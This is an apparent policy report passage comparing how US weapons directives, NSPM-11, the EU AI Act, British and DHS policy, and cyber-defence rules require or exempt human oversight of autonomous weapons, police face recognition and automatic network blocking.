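A ship's operations room is in some ways a harder place to stay alert than a laboratory. A real attack may never come during a sailor's career, whereas even the rarest targets in the 1969 experiment appeared about once every 100 seconds. But sailors also work in teams, train together and know that a mistake could kill them. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge that researchers often make their tasks less realistic to measure performance more precisely. Laboratory results are therefore good evidence that attention will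 fall during a quiet watch, but not of how far. The aircraft experiments are closer to the subject of this report, but the participants judged still pictures and had little to lose. They were also mostly young people or members of the public, not officers with years of command, and their advisers were right only about half the time.

Police on the street can question the person in front of them, but participants in face-matching experiments can't. The 2019 observations of London officers at work are therefore better evidence about policing than any laboratory score. The experiments are still relevant to the moment before the stop, when an officer with a phone compares a moving stranger with an old photograph that the software has already matched to them. Officials may also be more careful because they know the consequences, but Mueller and colleagues note that a study with police and border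 staff would have to confirm this.

Most alerts in a security centre are false, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes checking them as tedious and monotonous. The vigilance findings suggest that analysts may become too ready to dismiss alerts, whereas people in the face experiments were often too ready to accept a verdict. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, review 119 publications on software that filters, ranks and groups alerts before an analyst sees them. If the software removes mostly false alerts, real attacks make up a larger share of the rest, which should make analysts less likely to dismiss them. Someone would still need to check a sample of the discarded alerts for real attacks.

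## What laws and directives require, and whom they exempt

In the experiments, people who approved a machine's proposals missed many of its errors. Few of the legal texts on automated weapons, surveillance and cyber defence require even that a person approve each action. Most of their requirements apply earlier, when officials test a system, approve it and decide who may use it.

### Human judgment in American weapons policy

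The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the directive requires people to be involved in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it does not require them to control the weapon manually. Many people wrongly take the directive to mean that a person must approve each attack. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although a number of news reports have said it does. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment differs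 between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

A commander may meet the directive's requirement for human judgment just by authorising a weapon in advance to spend an hour searching a set area for a set type of target. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the directive doesn't require this.

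A flexible standard makes sense because a rule strict enough for an air strike that staff plan for days would make a ship's Phalanx gun useless against a missile that arrives in seconds. But the flexibility also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that someone has broken the standard.

The directive's other duties are firmer. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system takes by itself. The Patriot accident of April 2003 shows why this matters, because an officer ordered his launchers to "ready" without realising that the system would then fire.

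### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon that selects targets itself is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can override it.

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. In the second review, the officials must verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, and that engineers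 can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or staffed bases against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

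The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials must document why the exemption applies.

The table applies these rules to systems from several countries as if the US military were fielding all of them.

| System | Likely class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
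| Phalanx in automatic mode | Supervised autonomous weapon defending a crewed ship | Exempt |
| Drone with terminal guidance to a target the pilot marked | Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode |
| Harpy or V2U | Autonomous weapon | Required |
| Sentry gun that fires at people unless a supervisor intervenes | Supervised autonomous weapon, but with human targets | Required |
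| Maven Smart System | Probably not a weapon system, though CSIS wants such software to count as one | Directive does not apply |
| Software that blocks network traffic | Cyberspace capability | Directive does not apply |

The Harpy needs a review because people choose only the type of radar it attacks, and under the directive a type of target is not a specific group. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, whether they defend a network or attack one.

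The exemption for supervised defence makes sense for weapons that have only seconds to act. But it probably also covers Patriot when it fires automatically at a missile heading for a base, and Patriot has one of the worst records of hitting friendly aircraft. Supervision requires only that an operator be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a gun may qualify even if nobody could have stopped its first mistaken burst.

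### Weapons on the borderline

Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a case that the definitions do not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to strike a specific formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. That distinction determines whether the swarm is semi-autonomous, and therefore whether it needed senior approval.

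Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their users choose to operate them that way. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can find and track targets and coordinate with each other. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. Under the directive, commanders need new approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. This is a real limit, but it depends on the unit's obedience, since the same aircraft could also operate autonomously.

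Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. The Pentagon has not directly denied fielding one.

### Changes after approval, and waivers

The directive also requires suitable testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational tests, to ensure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what officials approved, the weapon needs a new senior review.

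These rules fit retraining but would be hard to apply to online learning, in which the system changes without a release that engineers could test first. The directive requires services to monitor for changes that call for more tests, though it doesn't mention online learning. Testing could also delay an army that retrains its drones as often as Ukraine does. The directive partly addresses this by requiring testers to use automated tools whenever feasible.

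The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". In the defence law for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress required the Pentagon to tell its defence committees about any such waiver within 30 days. The provision, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the notice to give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The notice is unclassified, but the secretary can put details in a classified annex.

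A weapon could be in combat for four weeks before the congressional committees hear of it. Congress can't veto the waiver, though it could cut the weapon's funding later. The notification requirement also doesn't cover weapons that never needed a review, such as Phalanx, because they need no waiver. A separate law requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

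### NSPM-11 and the dispute with Anthropic

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that.

No updated directive had become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. It would be harder to keep a revision from Congress, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. Until an update appears, the 2023 text is the best available guide to American policy.

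The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report them to two of the president's advisers.

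The restriction stems from a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Claude was already part of Maven, so Anthropic evidently did not object to all military targeting. The contract was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons subject to senior review.

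The government has a strong argument about reliability. A commander can't rely on software that a company might shut off mid-battle, and an enemy who hacked the company could shut it off too. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 also showed how much damage a supplier can do by accident when it can change software on millions of machines at once.

But the restriction removes one of the parties that could stop a system. If Anthropic found that a model had begun to misidentify ambulances, it could warn the Pentagon but not withdraw the model on its own. The memorandum leaves that decision to the government, which must keep its AI "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That requirement protects people on the ground only if officials act on the warnings they receive. Before the strike on the school in Minab, officials ignored repeated software warnings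 to re-verify old intelligence, according to CNN's sources.

The restriction's reach is also uncertain. A contract can forbid a company to shut down a model, but the company could still do so if it runs the model on its own servers. To remove that ability, the Pentagon would probably need a copy of the model on its own computers. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects agencies to write the memorandum's principles into their contracts.

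Observers disagree about how much NSPM-11 changes. Crowell & Moring thinks the updated directive could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Horowitz, who ran the experiments on automation bias and helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that "there's a lot more continuity here than change". The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum endorses constitutional rights in words only. Horowitz's reading fits the public text, which keeps the requirements for testing and for commanders' accountability. But NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, and nobody outside government can judge what it adds.

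### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Most weapons that shoot down drones to protect a base would fall under the exemption for supervised defence, so ordinary safety and legal reviews are the main checks on them. A memo that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 speeds up those reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A military service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are to issue interim approvals where tests show low or manageable risk.

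As Vincent reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026), a version of the guidance dated 5 November directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Anyone who rejects a request must also sign an explanation. Delay does carry a risk, since drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, but an official who doubts a weapon now has more to lose by refusing it. The memo does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons.

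Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for its first operations. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

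### The Geneva conference of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. General humanitarian law still applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Governments have discussed more specific rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

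*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 parties ended their review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Instead they gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an "instrument". Anews reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Before the conference, the experts had reached consensus on possible elements of the text, but not on its legal status.

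UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on one, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states must be outside it.

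Campaigners blamed major military powers, including Russia and the United States, for the weaker result. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a mandate that most others support. Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States does not support a ban, and in a 2018 paper it argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. American officials have said that the United States may have to develop such weapons if competitors do.

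The American argument about accuracy may be right for some weapons and wrong for others, and it is weakest where software has to judge people. The International Committee of the Red Cross reflects this difference in its proposal to ban autonomous weapons that directly target humans or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Phalanx could stay in use under such a rule, but a sentry gun that fires at human figures without approval could not. The drones that flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia are harder to classify, because they seem to have aimed at an object, missed it and killed three people.

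Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called the mandate a missed opportunity. The mandate creates no new restrictions. Compliance with a treaty would be hard to prove, because a software setting may be the only difference between a drone that needs approval and one that doesn't.

### Face recognition under the EU's AI Act

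The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 contains much stricter rules, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. An EU member state's army could use software like Lavender without breaking the Act, but the Act would apply if police used the same software to look for burglars.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

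Even then, a member state has to pass a law allowing the practice. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. Police may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the software's output alone.

London's deployments would probably fail several of these tests. A police officer, not a judge, approves the Met's watchlist, and the list includes people under court restrictions who are not suspected of a new crime. The EU ban covers only live searches by police or on their behalf, so searches of recorded video fall under looser rules. If a private network like Project NOLA sent police tips unasked, it would be unclear whether it was acting on their behalf, though its operator would face other difficulties under EU data protection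 law.

The Act's duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include remote face recognition. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Awareness may not be enough, because urging people to concentrate made no difference in the vigilance experiments.

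More concretely, the Act bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is hard for two officers to do while a suspect is walking past, and the Act lets EU or national law waive the requirement for police and border work where it would be disproportionate.

These oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban on most police use of live facial recognition remains in force, so for now the EU restricts when police may use it more firmly than it regulates how they check a match.

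### Britain's general law and an American ban with waivers

Britain has no statute on live facial recognition. Police rely on their common-law powers and must follow general laws on human rights, data protection and equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Forces then tightened their policies, and the College of Policing wrote national guidance. In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy, which suggests that a sufficiently precise policy can be lawful without a dedicated statute.

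The government nevertheless consulted on a dedicated legal framework until February 2026. It has since announced plans for a law and a regulator that could halt deployments. Until Parliament passes such a law, a force can change many of the limits on its cameras, including the threshold and the length of the watchlist, as long as it stays within the general law.

The US Department of Homeland Security, whose agencies police the borders and immigration, revised its AI directive in September 2026. The department still bans improper large-scale monitoring and still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for an arrest, search or seizure, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. But its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including these bans, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy and the officer documents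 the reasons.

FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objects that the waiver requires no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or end date. On paper, the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons is more tightly controlled, because Congress must be told about it and how long it is expected to last. In the same month, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a Homeland Security agency, awarded a $125 million contract for services that would allow it to monitor a million people. The agency says the directive applies to any AI used under the contract, and there is no public evidence that it has sought a waiver.

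### Few binding rules for automatic cyber defence

Private companies face hardly any rules about who must approve it when software blocks traffic or isolates computers on their own networks. The EU's AI Act treats some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but an explanatory passage in it says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. This exclusion makes sense for a filter that has three seconds to stop a flood of traffic, but it is harder to defend for software that can isolate a hospital server.

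In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published guidance on AI agents. A company can ignore it without penalty. CISA can issue binding orders only to civilian federal agencies.

Some general laws apply. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, energy suppliers and other important organisations to manage cyber risks, handle incidents and keep their services running. A hospital whose security software repeatedly shut down its own wards could be in breach, but the directive does not prescribe who decides what the software blocks. EU data protection law limits decisions made solely by machines if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Locking an employee out for an hour would rarely qualify, though suspending a self-employed driver's account for a month might. US computer crime law generally bars a company's defences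 from accessing an attacker's machines without permission, which protects outsiders more than the company's own staff.

The case for leaving oversight of automatic blocking to the companies that use it is that they suffer much of the harm from a wrong block, they know which machines matter, and a legal duty to approve every block would give fast attackers an advantage. The case is weaker where the harm falls on customers or patients. A requirement to log every automatic block and report the harmful ones would not slow the software down, and it would produce the error counts that sellers now keep to themselves.

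### Where practice departs from the text

Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained on a weapon's abilities and limits. The current version had been in force for almost two years when the crew of USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024. Navy investigators blamed poor joint training. Certifying that a sailor has completed a course doesn't establish that the ship's crew has practised with the pilots it is supposed to protect.

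For systems that nominate targets, laws and directives assign responsibility but don't set a minimum standard for human review. Commanders must take feasible precautions, but no public rule specifies how long an analyst must spend reviewing a target or how recent a satellite image must be. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target can claim to have reviewed it, and a court would have to decide whether a more thorough review was feasible.

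Police can avoid a rule by arguing that it doesn't cover what they did, as the New Orleans department did when it claimed that sending Project NOLA a suspect's photograph was not a "use" of facial recognition. They can get around a ban on relying "solely" on AI output in a similar way, because an officer who glances at the photograph before making an arrest has arguably relied on something else as well. Training rules can also go unmonitored, as the ICO's audit of the Met found.

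Companies often take more precautions in cyber defence than the law requires. CrowdStrike began releasing its detection rules in stages after its own failure, and Darktrace's customers choose confirmation mode because they fear mistakes. These safeguards are voluntary, and the seller or the customer can drop them. A manager can usually switch the software to full autonomy without getting approval from anyone outside the company or informing them.
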